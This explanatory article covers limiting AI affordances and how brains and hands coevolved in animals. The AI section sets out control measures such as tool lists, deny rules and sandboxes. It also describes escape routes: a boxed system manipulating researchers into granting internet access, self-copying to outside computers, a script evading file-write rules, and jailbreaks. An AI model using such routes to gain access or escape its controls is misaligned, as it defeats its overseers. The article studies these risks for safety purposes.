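# Limiting what an AI system can do: affordances and the danger of capable AI

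## What affordances are and how an AI system acts

In AI safety, an affordance is anything in an AI system's surroundings that the system can use to affect the world. Examples include a web browser, a payment account, a robot arm and a person who will act on the system's advice. Limiting affordances means withholding some of these, or restricting how the system may use them, so that a capable system has fewer ways to cause harm.

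Limiting affordances is appealing partly because a developer can read the list of a system's tools and remove one, while it is much harder to establish what the system is able to do. Success on a capability test depends heavily on the examples chosen and on how the tester words the task, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it particularly challenging to make sure that a capability is absent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organization Apollo Research, add that researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead people to lose control of an AI system, or on how much of each it would take, and recommend working on affordances in the meantime.

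### An idea from the psychology of perception

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance." In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, he defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "what it provides or furnishes, either for good or ill." A flat, rigid, level surface at knee height affords sitting. Knee height differs between a child and an adult, so whether a surface works as a seat depends on the person as well as its height. Similarly, a hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and the surface of a pond supports a water bug, while a horse would sink.

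In 1984, the psychologist William Warren measured one such boundary, for stairs. According to the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability*, people judged that they could climb a step if its height did not exceed 88 percent of their leg length. The limit depends on both the step and the climber.

*Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) formalizes an affordance as a three-place relation, $\varphi(a, o, e)$, which means that the object $o$ affords a certain action to the actor $a$ in the environment $e$. Changing any of the three may remove the affordance. For example, a payment account affords spending to a model that can write a valid payment request and runs inside a program that will pass the request on. Without that program, the model cannot use the account.

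Two more of Gibson's observations matter for AI. First, an affordance exists whether or not anyone has noticed it or needs it. A postbox affords mailing letters even to people with no letter to send. By the same reasoning, a password left in a file is an affordance for an AI system that can read the file, even if nobody intended it as one. Second, other animals and other people provide the "richest and most elaborate" affordances.

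### The definition for AI systems

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, define a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world." Unlike Gibson, who included the animal's abilities in the affordance itself, they account for the system's abilities separately from what its surroundings supply. An auditor can then hold one fixed and ask what happens when the other changes.

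The framework is a chain of causes. It starts with the institutions and rules that govern AI development, and runs through decisions about training, deployment and security, the data and computing power used in training, and what the model learns from them. These lead to a system's absolute capabilities, meaning everything it could do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The available affordances determine which capabilities the system can exercise. All of these factors shape its behaviors, the outputs it actually produces, which in turn affect the world. A chatbot that could write abuse but usually declines has the capability but lacks the propensity. Users who "jailbreak" it, wording a request to get past the refusals, show that it had the capability. A system that could browse the web but has no connection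 has the capability but lacks the affordance.

Sharkey and colleagues use two terms to describe how much of a system's absolute capability is available at a given moment. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to obtain others. Their example is GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, which might not be able to add two six-digit numbers. Given a web browser, it could find a calculator page, so adding the numbers is a reachable capability but not a contextual one. A model saved in cold storage has neither the contextual nor the reachable capability to chat, because someone else must first load it.

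Let $B(A)$ be the set of things a system can do with a set of affordances $A$, and let $A_0$ be its current affordances. Its contextual capabilities are $B(A_0)$. Its reachable capabilities are the union of $B(A)$ over every $A$ it could reach by acting from $A_0$. Its absolute capabilities are the union over every possible $A$. So the contextual capabilities lie inside the reachable ones, which lie inside the absolute ones.

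A new tool can therefore enlarge the other two kinds of capability, but it leaves the absolute capabilities unchanged because they already include, by definition, whatever the system could do with any tool. In practice, though, a tool usually comes with instructions, and Sharkey and colleagues count prompts as part of the system. A manual for hacking software, placed in the prompt, may enable the model to do something it could not do before, in which case the absolute capabilities have changed too.

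An AI system's contextual and absolute capabilities can differ greatly during training. While a language model learns from a fixed body of text, it can only output predictions of that text, so its contextual capabilities stay tiny, even though its absolute capabilities may be growing enormously.

On this account, a model's affordances depend on the software and machinery around it, its guardrails, whether it trains on fixed data or by interacting with an environment, and how widely the developer distributes it. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, therefore counts as a jump in affordances, as does giving it a new tool. Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine any such change beforehand. The term is also used in regulation. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers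 examine a model's affordances as a source of risk.

An affordance is different from authorization to use it in a particular way, which Stix and colleagues call a permission. In their example, a system can open a social media site and read the posts but is not authorized to publish any. A system that is authorized to post still cannot do so if it has no way to open the site.

The system that can open the site might be kept from posting by software or only by its instructions. If software between the system and the site discards every attempt, posting is no longer among the system's contextual capabilities. If the only obstacle is a sentence in its instructions, the system can still post, and whether it does depends on its propensity. People use the word "permission" for both cases, although they offer very different protection.

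### One tool call, step by step

A language model by itself produces text, and some models also produce images or sound. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a search, a code interpreter or a payment. Other software, which engineers call scaffolding, has to connect the two. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same design.

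Take a shop whose customer-service assistant can refund lost orders. A customer writes to complain that a parcel never came.

1. The shop's program sends the model the complaint along with a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and the format of its arguments, the details that the model must fill in. The model never receives the code behind the tool. The developer can impose a restriction here by leaving the refund tool off the list, or by narrowing its arguments. OpenAI advises developers to define a refund function with no arguments at all when the program already knows the order number. The advice is there to take work off the model, but it also means that the model cannot pick a different order to refund.

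2. The model writes a reply. If the reply contains a call to the refund tool, that call is still only text in an agreed format, and no money has moved. Training and written instructions have their influence at this point, by making some calls more likely than others.

3. The program reads the text, recognizes the call and checks it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software compares each call with rules that deny it, refer it to a person or allow it, and a matching "deny" rule beats any "allow" rule. Anthropic tells its users that the program enforces these rules and the model does not. Instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do and have no bearing on what the program lets through.

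4. If the call passes, the program runs the function, either on the shop's computers or on the AI company's servers. The function can reach only what its account and its machine can reach. The shop's bank might cap refunds at fifty dollars, say, or the operating system might confine the function to a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. These limits can hold where the check on the request fails. Anthropic gives a case: a rule can stop Claude Code's file tools and common shell commands from writing to a folder, and yet a script that the agent runs may open a file there itself.

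5. The program sends the result back to the model as more text. The model then writes another call or a final answer. Here the developer can strip sensitive details from the result, or end the exchange after a set number of rounds.

An agent is a model run in this loop so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. The slides of UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* reduce the restrictions on an agent to two questions: what it can touch and when it must ask for permission. Neither question covers the final answer in step 5, which goes to a person who can act on it in any way a person can.

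### A weak claim and a strong claim

Someone who holds that limiting affordances makes AI safer may have either of two claims in mind.

The weak claim is that a given system can do less harm directly with fewer affordances. Without a refund tool, the shop's assistant cannot pay out refunds, however capable it is. In the notation above, if $A'$ is part of $A$, then $B(A')$ is part of $B(A)$, because a system with extra tools can always leave them unused. This is close to true by definition. It is less certain how much potential harm a particular restriction removes, and how much usefulness is lost with it. Most tools worth giving to an AI system can both help and harm, like Gibson's knife, which affords cutting and also being cut. The claim is also only about what the system can do, not what it is likely to do, and an assistant that has lost its search tool may well make more mistakes.

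The strong claim is that restricting affordances keeps the risk low however capable the system is. This does not follow from the weak claim, which compares two sets of affordances for the same system. A more capable system may do more with the same few tools, so even $B(A_0)$ can grow while $A_0$ stays fixed.

Indirect influence is one challenge to the strong claim. Even if a system can only answer questions, some of its readers will act on what they read. This requires no new affordance because the system already has readers, but a developer who counts only tools will overlook them. The potential harm depends on what those readers are able to do and how much an answer can influence them to do it.

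The other challenge is that a system may gain new affordances. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the outside world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into giving it more access, such as to the internet. So although its contextual capabilities are small, its reachable capabilities are dangerously large. This example assumes a lot about how easily the researchers can be persuaded. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give systems broad access willingly, because a system that can do more is more valuable. A system could also gain affordances by being stolen or by copying itself to outside computers. Sharkey and colleagues point out that thieves have the most reason to steal the most capable systems, which are also the most likely to be able to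 copy themselves. Their framework treats capabilities and affordances as independent, but for these reasons they suspect that the two may rise together among the most capable systems. If so, restrictions would be least reliable for those systems, where they are most needed.

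## How hands and brains evolved together

Among animals, too, intelligence and the means to act on the world may have increased together. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature, so natural selection favors one only where it brings enough food, safety or offspring to outweigh these disadvantages. The benefit depends partly on the body. A monkey that works out that there is a grub under the bark gains nothing if it cannot get the bark off. In Gibson's terms, a hand gives an animal more affordances, and the hypothesis is that a large brain benefits an animal more when its body lets it act in many ways.

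Let $b$ stand for the size of an animal's brain and $h$ for the range of actions its body allows. Let $V(b,h)$ be the benefit to survival and reproduction, before subtracting what the brain and body cost. The hypothesis is then

$$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial b\,\partial h} > 0,$$

which means that an extra gram of brain adds more benefit in an animal with better hands. The inequality also works the other way round: a better hand adds more benefit in an animal with a bigger brain. If it holds, selection for either one should strengthen selection for the other, and species with unusually capable hands should tend to have unusually large brains. Biologists can check for that correlation, although other processes could produce it too.

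### Correcting for ancestry and body size

Chimpanzees and bonobos both have large brains and skilled hands, probably inherited from a common ancestor, so counting them as two separate confirmations of the hypothesis would overstate the evidence. Ordinary regression has this problem because it assumes that each species departs from the trend line independently of the others.

The usual remedy is phylogenetic generalized least squares, a regression that takes the family tree into account. In

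$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2 \Sigma_\lambda),$$

Here $y$ is the trait to explain (such as dexterity), $X$ holds the predictors (such as brain size), and $\varepsilon$ is each species' departure from the trend. The matrix $\Sigma_\lambda$ allows related species to depart in similar ways, especially if their ancestors shared a long history before splitting. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ from the data. At $\lambda = 0$, the departures are unrelated to ancestry, and the method reduces to ordinary regression. At $\lambda = 1$, relatives resemble each other as much as they would if the trait had drifted at random along the branches of the evolutionary tree.

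A gorilla has a bigger brain than a capuchin monkey largely because it is a bigger animal. Researchers therefore usually also add body mass to the predictors, so that the coefficient on brain size reflects differences among animals of equal mass. "Relative brain size" means brain size corrected for body mass.

### Primates at their food

For *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016) watched adults of 36 non-human primate species eat in zoos. They recorded 962 feeding bouts, each starting when an animal touched its food and lasting at most five minutes. They sorted hand use into eight types, based on whether the animal used one hand or two, whether both hands did the same thing, whether the fingers moved separately, and whether the hands held one object or two.

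They used Guttman scaling to rank the types by difficulty, rather than deciding in advance which were hardest. This method orders skills so that, as far as possible, any species that manages one skill also manages all the easier ones. Such a ranking need not exist, since some species might have had one set of skills and others a quite different set, but 86 percent of the species fitted the scale exactly. Handling two objects at once ranked highest, and moving the fingers separately ranked above moving them together. Each species' score is the average, across all its bouts, of the highest level it reached in each bout.

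Species with larger brains for their body mass had higher scores. With only brain size and body mass as predictors, doubling brain size at a given body mass was associated with a score about 0.9 of a level higher. The estimate of $\lambda$ was zero in this regression, so shared ancestry does not explain the link. Living fully on the ground rather than in trees was also associated with a score about 0.9 of a level higher. On the ground, an animal does not need its hands to hold on, and a tool it drops stays within reach. Diet quality made no difference.

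Heldstab and colleagues also compared their scores with two earlier compilations of primates' performance on cognitive tests. Genera that did better on the tests handled food in more complex ways, and test performance accounted for 55 percent of the variation among 15 genera in one compilation and 40 percent among 19 in the other. Test performance bears more directly on the hypothesis than brain size does, because the hypothesis is about what a brain can do. But tests of primates often involve handling objects, so some species may do well partly because they are good with their hands.

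For comparison, the team watched people eat in the cafeteria of the University of Zurich. Humans scored 5.40, the highest of any species and above the 4.98 expected for our brain size from the trend among other primates. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that walking upright freed our hands to become more skilled than our brain size alone would lead us to expect. They also see the result as evidence against the idea that purely social challenges enlarged the human brain, because our hands should then be less skilled than expected for our brain size. A gap of 0.42 in a single species is weak evidence for these conclusions, particularly since the cafeteria probably supplied cutlery, and a knife and fork make it easy to handle two objects at once.

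### What it costs to acquire the skills

Young primates acquire hand skills in almost the same order in every species. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2020), in *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny*, followed 128 captive animals of 36 species over more than seven years and recorded 10,936 bouts of object handling. An infant first grasps with one hand, using all its fingers together. Later it uses both hands in the same way, and then each hand differently. It then learns to move its fingers separately, first in one hand and then in both, and finally to handle several objects. Only the silvery gibbon departed from this order. It swings through trees by its arms and has long, hooked hands that are poorly suited to fine work.

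Infants gain the skills in nearly the same order in which the earlier study ranked them across adults of different species. Heldstab and colleagues conclude that the advanced skills depend on the simpler ones. If so, a species cannot evolve tool use without the simpler skills, and each young animal needs enough time to develop them.

Larger-brained species take longer to reach adult skill. A doubling of brain size is associated with about 50% more time, though part of this may reflect body size, since large animals generally mature slowly. The delay comes from starting later. Once larger-brained infants begin, they move through the levels of skill no more slowly than others. Until they reach adult skill, their growing brains use a lot of energy, and they often fail to get the food they try to extract. Young apes that had all the hand movements needed for tool use by about the age of weaning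 still got no food in their first attempts with tools.

On this account, complex handling is worth learning only in a species that lives long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning it. A skilled animal also finds more food and so tends to live longer. Long lives, large brains and skilled hands may therefore have favored one another, so the value of a hand would depend on lifespan as well as on the brain that controls it. A short-lived animal with a primate's hand and a large brain might die before the benefits of either made up for the resources spent developing it.

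### Thumbs in living and fossil species

Nobody can watch an extinct primate eat, but its bones survive. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, compared 95 living and fossil primate species. They used the length of the thumb relative to the index finger as a measure of dexterity, because a longer thumb makes it easier to pinch small objects. Specifically, they measured the bones in the palm at the base of each digit. Their main model is

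$$\ln(\text{thumb}) = \alpha + \beta_1 \ln(\text{finger}) + \beta_2 \ln(\text{brain}),$$

plus a departure for each species that allows for shared ancestry. Finger length stands in for the size of the animal. Adding body size as well did not change their conclusions.

The estimate of $\beta_2$ was between 0.11 and 0.13, which means that when finger length is the same, a brain twice as large goes with a thumb 8 or 9 percent longer. Because the positions of fossils on the family tree are uncertain, Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 possible trees, and the link held on every one. It was slightly weaker but still held when they left out the hominins (humans and the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees), so our own lineage did not create the correlation.

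Hominins have long thumbs relative to their fingers. But when Baker and colleagues accounted for brain size, only one hominin in their sample, *Australopithecus sediba*, still had a longer thumb than the trend for other primates predicts. A human thumb is about as long as expected for a primate with a human-sized brain.

The 28 living species that people have seen using tools do not have longer thumbs than other primates, and the link between thumb length and brain size is the same in both groups. Tool-using species did score about 0.9 of a level higher in the zoo study, but the two results are compatible because Heldstab and colleagues scored behavior while Baker and colleagues measured bone. Tool use also accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in the zoo scores. In both data sets, the connection with brain size extends well beyond tool use.

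Thumb length is a rough measure of dexterity, since joints and muscles also matter. For 41 species, Baker and colleagues checked it against a mechanical estimate of how far a hand can move a small object between thumb and index finger. Species with longer thumbs had a larger range, and the range also increased with brain size.

Across 49 species, thumb length correlated with the size of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain involved in perception, planning and voluntary movement. It did not correlate with the size of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to coordinate movement. Baker and colleagues had expected a link with both. Heldstab and colleagues had found the same pattern in a small sample in 2016, and suggested that complex handling is tied more closely to thinking than to motor skill. Baker and colleagues point out that the neocortex also contains the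 areas that direct the hands. They assume only that fine control of the hands needs extra brain tissue, not that a bigger brain means greater general intelligence.

If the extra tissue mostly steers the fingers, the correlation shows that skilled hands take a lot of brain tissue to control, not that planning or problem solving is more useful to an animal with hands. Brain size alone cannot separate these possibilities. The link with test performance favors a role for more general abilities, although animals with skilled hands may score better partly because they can handle the test materials more easily.

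### Complex bodies across the animal kingdom

Primates are closely related and have similar bodies, so a wider comparison has to go back to the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago and saw most major animal groups appear. Trestman (2013), in *The Cambrian Explosion and the Origins of Embodied Cognition*, uses the term "complex active bodies" for bodies with features including jointed or otherwise flexible appendages, many controllable movements, senses that work at a distance, and the ability to travel and handle objects. Only three of the roughly 34 phyla, the main divisions of the animal kingdom, contain animals with all of these features: the arthropods, such as insects and crabs; the chordates, which include all vertebrates; and the mollusks, where perhaps only the cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, qualify.

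Trestman argues that a body like this needs a particular kind of brain. The animal must keep track of where things are, combine properties such as color and smell into objects, and judge those objects by what its body can do to them. Claws and legs would be useless without these abilities, so Trestman proposes that a lineage must acquire the abilities before it can evolve the body. Giving a sponge an eye would not make it a hunter, because it could neither interpret the image nor act on it.

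In support of this, Trestman argues that every lineage has either both the body and the mental abilities or neither. But an animal's body is almost the only evidence of what it could perceive 520 million years ago, so the fossils give little independent evidence that the abilities came first.

Coombs and Trestman (2024), in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, studied the idea more systematically by recording whether each of 17 lineages has each of 35 traits of the body, senses, brain, movement and behavior. They assumed that complex brains and cognition evolved in only three lineages, the vertebrates, cephalopods and euarthropods (which include insects, spiders and crustaceans), and looked for traits that set those three apart.

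Coombs and Trestman call six traits pivotal: flexible limbs, high-resolution eyes, mobile eyes, layered visual regions in the brain, fast movement and a sense of the body's rotation in three dimensions. All six help an animal see while it moves and direct its movements by sight. They cite an estimate that high-resolution eyes require about a thousand times as much information processing as low-resolution ones. They add that flexible limbs would have been little use for complex movement without a brain to guide them.

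Coombs and Trestman leave the ability to handle objects off the list and class it as an intermediate trait, because some lineages without complex brains have it too. This narrows what the primate results can support, since across the whole animal kingdom the ability to grip does not by itself go with a complex brain. A combination of limbs, speed and sight distinguishes the three lineages.

Annelids, the phylum of earthworms and bristle worms, fall in between. They have all 11 of the intermediate traits but only four of the nine most advanced ones, and those four occur together in one highly mobile group of bristle worms. Some fossil annelids seem to have had more complex nervous systems than their living relatives, so the phylum may have lost traits.

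Coombs and Trestman chose the three lineages first and plotted only traits that all three share, so their survey could not have found a complex brain in a lineage without flexible limbs. Layered visual regions are also part of the brain, so it is less surprising that they occur with complex brains. Complex brains arose in only three of the 17 lineages, so the sample of complex brains is small.

### The critics, and the order of events

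In *Complex cognition in context*, one of twenty commentaries published alongside the survey, Loi, Ponkshe and colleagues (2025) object that the survey neglects ecology and judges other animals by human standards. They want researchers to study each species in light of its own senses, social life and surroundings. Where an animal lives does affect the problems it faces, and must affect how useful hands are to it. The zoo study gives some support to this objection, since ground-living species tended to handle objects in more complex ways than other species with similar relative brain sizes.

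Like several other critics, Loi and colleagues thought the survey gave vision too much weight, and they asked why echolocation should demand less of a brain. In their reply, *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2025) say that they had included other senses and that vision emerged from the comparison. They add that echolocation evolved much later, in animals whose brains were already adapted to sight. They concede that their categories of learning were too broad and that researchers know too little about learning in many of the simpler lineages. They respond to the complaint that members of the three lineages differ enormously from one another by saying that what each lineage has in common may matter just as much.

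Some commentators argued that changes in brain architecture drove the changes in behavior and cognition. Coombs and Trestman reply that their analysis shows that certain traits of the body, senses and brain occur together, not that complex brains "precede or drive" complex bodies. This is more cautious than Trestman's 2013 claim that the mental abilities had to come first.

In *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity*, Chipman (2026) argues for that order on different grounds. During the early Cambrian, food webs gained more levels and predators became common, so animals had more signals to detect and respond to. Selection favored brains with more specialized regions, and building such a brain takes more elaborate control over when and where genes are active. Chipman proposes that evolution then reused the same genetic machinery to build other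 organs, such as a gut with distinct sections or a body divided into segments. More varied organs let animals take up more ways of life. The proposal covers arthropods, mollusks and annelids, but not vertebrates, because their mineralized skeletons make it hard to tell what drove their expansion.

Fossils do not yet show which evolved first. The earliest arthropod body fossils, trilobites from about 521 million years ago, already have the full arthropod body plan. Neuroscience News' account of the paper, *Brain-First Hypothesis*, describes testing as a task for future work in genetics and developmental biology. If Chipman is right, researchers should find that gene networks now at work in other organs had an earlier role in the brain.

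Chipman's proposal would also explain why complex brains and bodies occur together without assuming that either makes the other more valuable. Evolution would have reused the brain's genetic machinery to build the rest of the body, so the two would occur together even if $\partial^2 V/\partial b\,\partial h$ were zero. Evidence that brains came first would therefore not by itself confirm that a brain is more valuable to an animal that can do more.

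The primate correlations also have several possible explanations. Better hands may have made larger brains useful enough to outweigh their drawbacks, or larger brains may have favored better hands by giving them more uses. Both may have happened in turn, which is the feedback loop that Heldstab and colleagues favor for humans. Something else, such as a move to the ground or a longer life, may have favored brains and hands separately. The regressions cannot show which explanation is right. Baker and colleagues predict thumb length from brain size, but setting up the equation that way does not show that brain size drove thumb length, because a correlation is the same in both directions.

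A few species depart from the trend. *Australopithecus sediba* had a very long thumb and a small brain, but in mechanical models its thumb appears less effective at pressing against the fingers than the thumbs of our own genus. The aye-aye, a large-brained lemur from Madagascar, has long, thin fingers that look unsuited to complex handling, yet it handles food in more complex ways than other lemurs. Gibbons have hands built for swinging and handle food less skillfully than expected for their brain size. Together, the aye-aye and gibbons show that a brain can sometimes, but not always, partly make up for an awkward hand.

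## Intelligent animals without hands, and what carries over to AI

If a large brain is more useful to an animal with capable hands, large brains should be rare among animals without hands. Toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, are the most obvious exception. Their flippers cannot grip anything, yet their brains are larger relative to body size than those of any primate except humans.

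### What whales do with a large brain

Whales descend from hoofed land mammals and first appeared about 55 million years ago. The earliest ones did not have especially large brains. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) dates the big increase in brain size relative to the body to the first toothed whales, around 34 million years ago. Bodies shrank a good deal at the same time, so brains grew less than that increase suggests.

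The neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that whales' brains grew to keep themselves warm as the oceans cooled. Whale brains contain many glial cells (non-neuronal brain cells), some of which Manger believed produce heat. On this view, a whale's large brain is not evidence of intelligence. Marino and colleagues reply that cold usually favors bigger bodies, which lose heat more slowly, but toothed whales became smaller. They add that whales were already large enough to cope with the cooling.

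Marino and colleagues think that social life explains much of the growth. Bottlenose dolphins form alliances that join with other alliances, which is rare outside humans. Individuals sometimes switch sides, and they take on different roles when they cooperate. Dolphins and other whales also learn calls and feeding methods from one another, and killer whale mothers may teach their calves to catch seals on beaches. In such a society, an animal benefits from recognizing the others, remembering who is allied with whom, and changing its behavior when the alliances change.

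This evidence comes from living whales, so it shows how they use their brains now, not why whale brains grew 34 million years ago. Echolocation fits the timing better, because the skull and ear seem to have changed to support it at about the time the brain grew. Marino and colleagues accept that early toothed whales may have used their larger brains partly to process echoes. Social life could have become important later.

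Dolphins do have some ways to handle things. Some hold sponges and use them to probe crevices for prey. Captive dolphins can also get some use of a human swimmer's hands by directing the swimmer to an object. They point with their snout and body, and check whether the swimmer is paying attention.

### Other animals as a substitute for hands

An animal can also get more done by acting with others of its own kind. Wolves that hunt in packs can kill prey much larger than themselves, as Lea and Osthaus (2018), in *In what sense are dogs special?*, point out, and bottlenose dolphins organize group hunts to attack large shoals of fish. This suggests a second way for intelligence to pay off. Let $s$ stand for how much an animal can accomplish through other members of its group, so that the benefit from the previous section becomes $V(b,h,s)$. The second route requires

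$$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial b\,\partial s} > 0,$$

which means that extra brain is worth more to an animal that can get more done through its companions. A dolphin could then gain a lot from a large brain even with $h$ close to zero.

Social life can also favor intelligence because other animals are rivals. An animal that outwits them for mates or rank benefits from its brain without getting others to act for it. This benefit does not make up for missing hands. Dolphin alliances probably involve both kinds of benefit, since an ally is a helper that is mostly useful against rivals.

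Hunting in a group does not always let an animal do more than it could alone, either. Lea and Osthaus report that birds of prey quite often hunt in groups, but that these groups mostly show no sign of cooperation, do no better than single birds and take no larger prey. A leopard hunting alone can kill an eland several times its own weight by ambushing it.

### Carnivores as a test of both routes

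Carnivores vary widely in how they use their forepaws and in how social they are. Cheetahs rarely use their forepaws for anything but moving around, while giant pandas constantly use theirs to grasp and turn food. Some species live alone and others live in large groups.

Iwaniuk (2000), in *The Evolution of Skilled Forelimb Movements in Carnivorans*, filmed 41 species while they ate and scored each on 20 items, such as whether it could rotate its lower forelimb or pick food up with one paw. After correcting for shared ancestry, Iwaniuk found no link between dexterity and relative brain size, or between dexterity and neocortex size in the 11 species with data on it. Dexterity depended on ancestry and diet. Species in the dog-like branch of the order, which includes bears and raccoons, tended to score higher than those in the cat-like branch, and species that specialized in vertebrate prey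 scored lower.

The zoo study of primates found the opposite. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that limb anatomy explains the difference. Primate forelimbs are adapted for grasping, whereas the anatomy of a paw may limit how dexterous a carnivore can become, even if more dexterity would be useful. Iwaniuk suggests instead that fine movements may not require more brain tissue, since better connections could be enough. The index records which movements an animal makes but not what it achieves with them, so it only indirectly measures what a paw lets an animal do.

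*Big Cat Coalitions*, a comparison of brain regions in cats, discusses a later experiment in which zoologists tested problem solving directly. They gave 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species a steel mesh box with food inside and a sliding bolt on the door. Forty-nine animals, from 23 species, opened it. Species with larger brains for their body mass succeeded more often. Animals that used their forelimbs in more varied ways also tended to succeed more often, but this trend was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$), so the experiment doesn't establish whether dexterity helped.

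The experiment supports the idea that larger brains help carnivores solve problems. It provides less evidence about whether a larger brain helps more when the paws are more dexterous, because the statistical model added the effects of brain size and dexterity together. Testing this would also require a term for their interaction.

Animals from social species were no better at opening the box than those from solitary species. Nine of the 13 bears opened it, but none of the five mongooses did, although banded mongooses live in groups of about 24. But each animal worked on the latch alone, so the test could not show whether social animals are better at getting things done through others. A letter in the review Inference argues more broadly against the social explanation for the evolution of large brains, because the correlation between group size and brain size in monkeys and apes does not hold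 in other animal groups.

Comparisons within single families give more support to the idea that social life favors intelligence. According to *Big Cat Coalitions*, the front part of the cerebrum is relatively larger in spotted hyenas than in less social hyenas, and larger in coatis than in their less social relatives in the raccoon family. Lions also did better than leopards and tigers on a similar puzzle box. Yet in figures that Iwaniuk cites, a lion's brain is only 0.83 times the size expected for its body, while the average for the solitary jaguar, leopard and tiger is 1.18. If living in groups made lions better at solving problems, it did so without giving them larger brains overall for their body size.

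Brain size may be the wrong measure. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* argues that the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex matters more. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles* reports that raccoon brains are packed with neurons, while brown bear brains have strikingly few. Bears were still the most successful family in the puzzle-box experiment, although the bears tested included four other species.

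### Beaks, jaws and arms

Birds' forelimbs are wings, and many birds handle objects with the beak. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* (Arold, 2021) cites reports of tool use in 104 bird species. Parrot and songbird brains contain, on average, twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass, which helps explain how a crow can match a monkey with a much larger brain on some tasks.

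Bird species seen feeding in new ways more often tend to have larger forebrains for their body size. The review *Behavioral flexibility* describes this pattern across 17 orders of birds, based on published anecdotes. Laboratory results are consistent with it. In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, songbird species with larger brains solved more problems. So did species known for inventing new feeding techniques, but a record of trying new kinds of food made no difference. A new technique requires the bird to do something different with its body, so this result fits the idea that a brain helps a bird find more uses for its beak.

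Fish have no grasping limbs, so they have to use tools with their mouths. Some wrasses, a family of mostly reef-dwelling fish, carry a shellfish to a rock or piece of coral and slam it against the surface until it breaks. The behavior is somewhat flexible, since some wrasses in aquariums smash large food pellets in the same way. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 species of fish and found that the two tool users had the largest brains for their body size. The extra volume in the enlarged regions of wrasse brains came largely from thick bundles of fibers connecting one region to another, and these regions did not hold a greater share of the brain's cells. Both tool users are wrasses, so they may have inherited their large brains from a common ancestor, and two species are too few to show that tool use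 was the reason.

A beak or a pair of jaws can therefore do some of what a hand does. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, because it explains why intelligent animals don't need fingers. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost every animal has a mouth, and if any body part can count as a manipulator, a biologist can find one in any species that turns out to be intelligent.

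Octopuses have eight flexible arms and a large nervous system, as the hypothesis predicts. Most live alone, so they gain little from companions, and they have little time to learn because their lives are short and they die after breeding. An octopus has to make up for the resources its brain uses much sooner than a large-brained primate does, and it has no parents to learn from. A long life may therefore be necessary for acquiring skills the way primates do, but not for intelligence in general.

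### The octopus, the dolphin and technology

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, used octopuses and dolphins to ask how easily intelligence evolves. Chimpanzees are less helpful because they share a recent ancestor with us. Our last common ancestor with dolphins was a small mammal that lived alongside the dinosaurs. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was probably under a centimeter long and had a very simple brain. Armstrong assumes that the small mammal was less intelligent than a modern octopus. If so, evolution went from almost no brain to an octopus's intelligence in one lineage, and from below that level to a dolphin's in another. Armstrong concludes that dolphin-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, assuming intelligence can be placed on something like a single scale.

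Neither octopuses nor dolphins developed technology, and a commenter on the post suggested that different obstacles had stopped them. If humans became so intelligent by competing with one another for status, octopuses would not have faced that pressure, because they are solitary. Dolphins are social enough to face it, but they have no limb for fine work and so could not make complex tools. On this view, a technological species needs both a social group and something like hands.

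Other readers doubted that the body was the main problem. One argued that the sea offers little reward for using tools, whatever limbs an animal has. There are few sticks, a thrown stone does not go far, and nothing burns, so animals there cannot smelt metal. Tool use and building are far more common among land animals. Since octopuses and dolphins both live in the sea, comparing them cannot separate the effects of body and habitat. Another reader pointed out that octopuses die after mating and cannot pass on a culture. Someone replied that relatives who never mated could raise and teach the young, but they would have a weaker genetic interest in doing so than parents.

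Hands have evidently not been enough to produce human-like intelligence on land either. Arold notes that many dinosaurs walked on two legs with their forelimbs free, and that some small, birdlike ones had a grasping hand with an opposable digit. Arold thinks human-like intelligence is most useful to an animal that can both use tools and pass on what it learns. Many species do some of each, so Arold doubts that a lack of suitable species explains why only humans developed it. Arold proposes that such intelligence usually does an animal more harm than good, partly because it brings emotional and social complexity. But nobody can yet estimate how likely the necessary traits are to occur together in one species, so the combination may still be rare enough to explain why only humans developed such intelligence.

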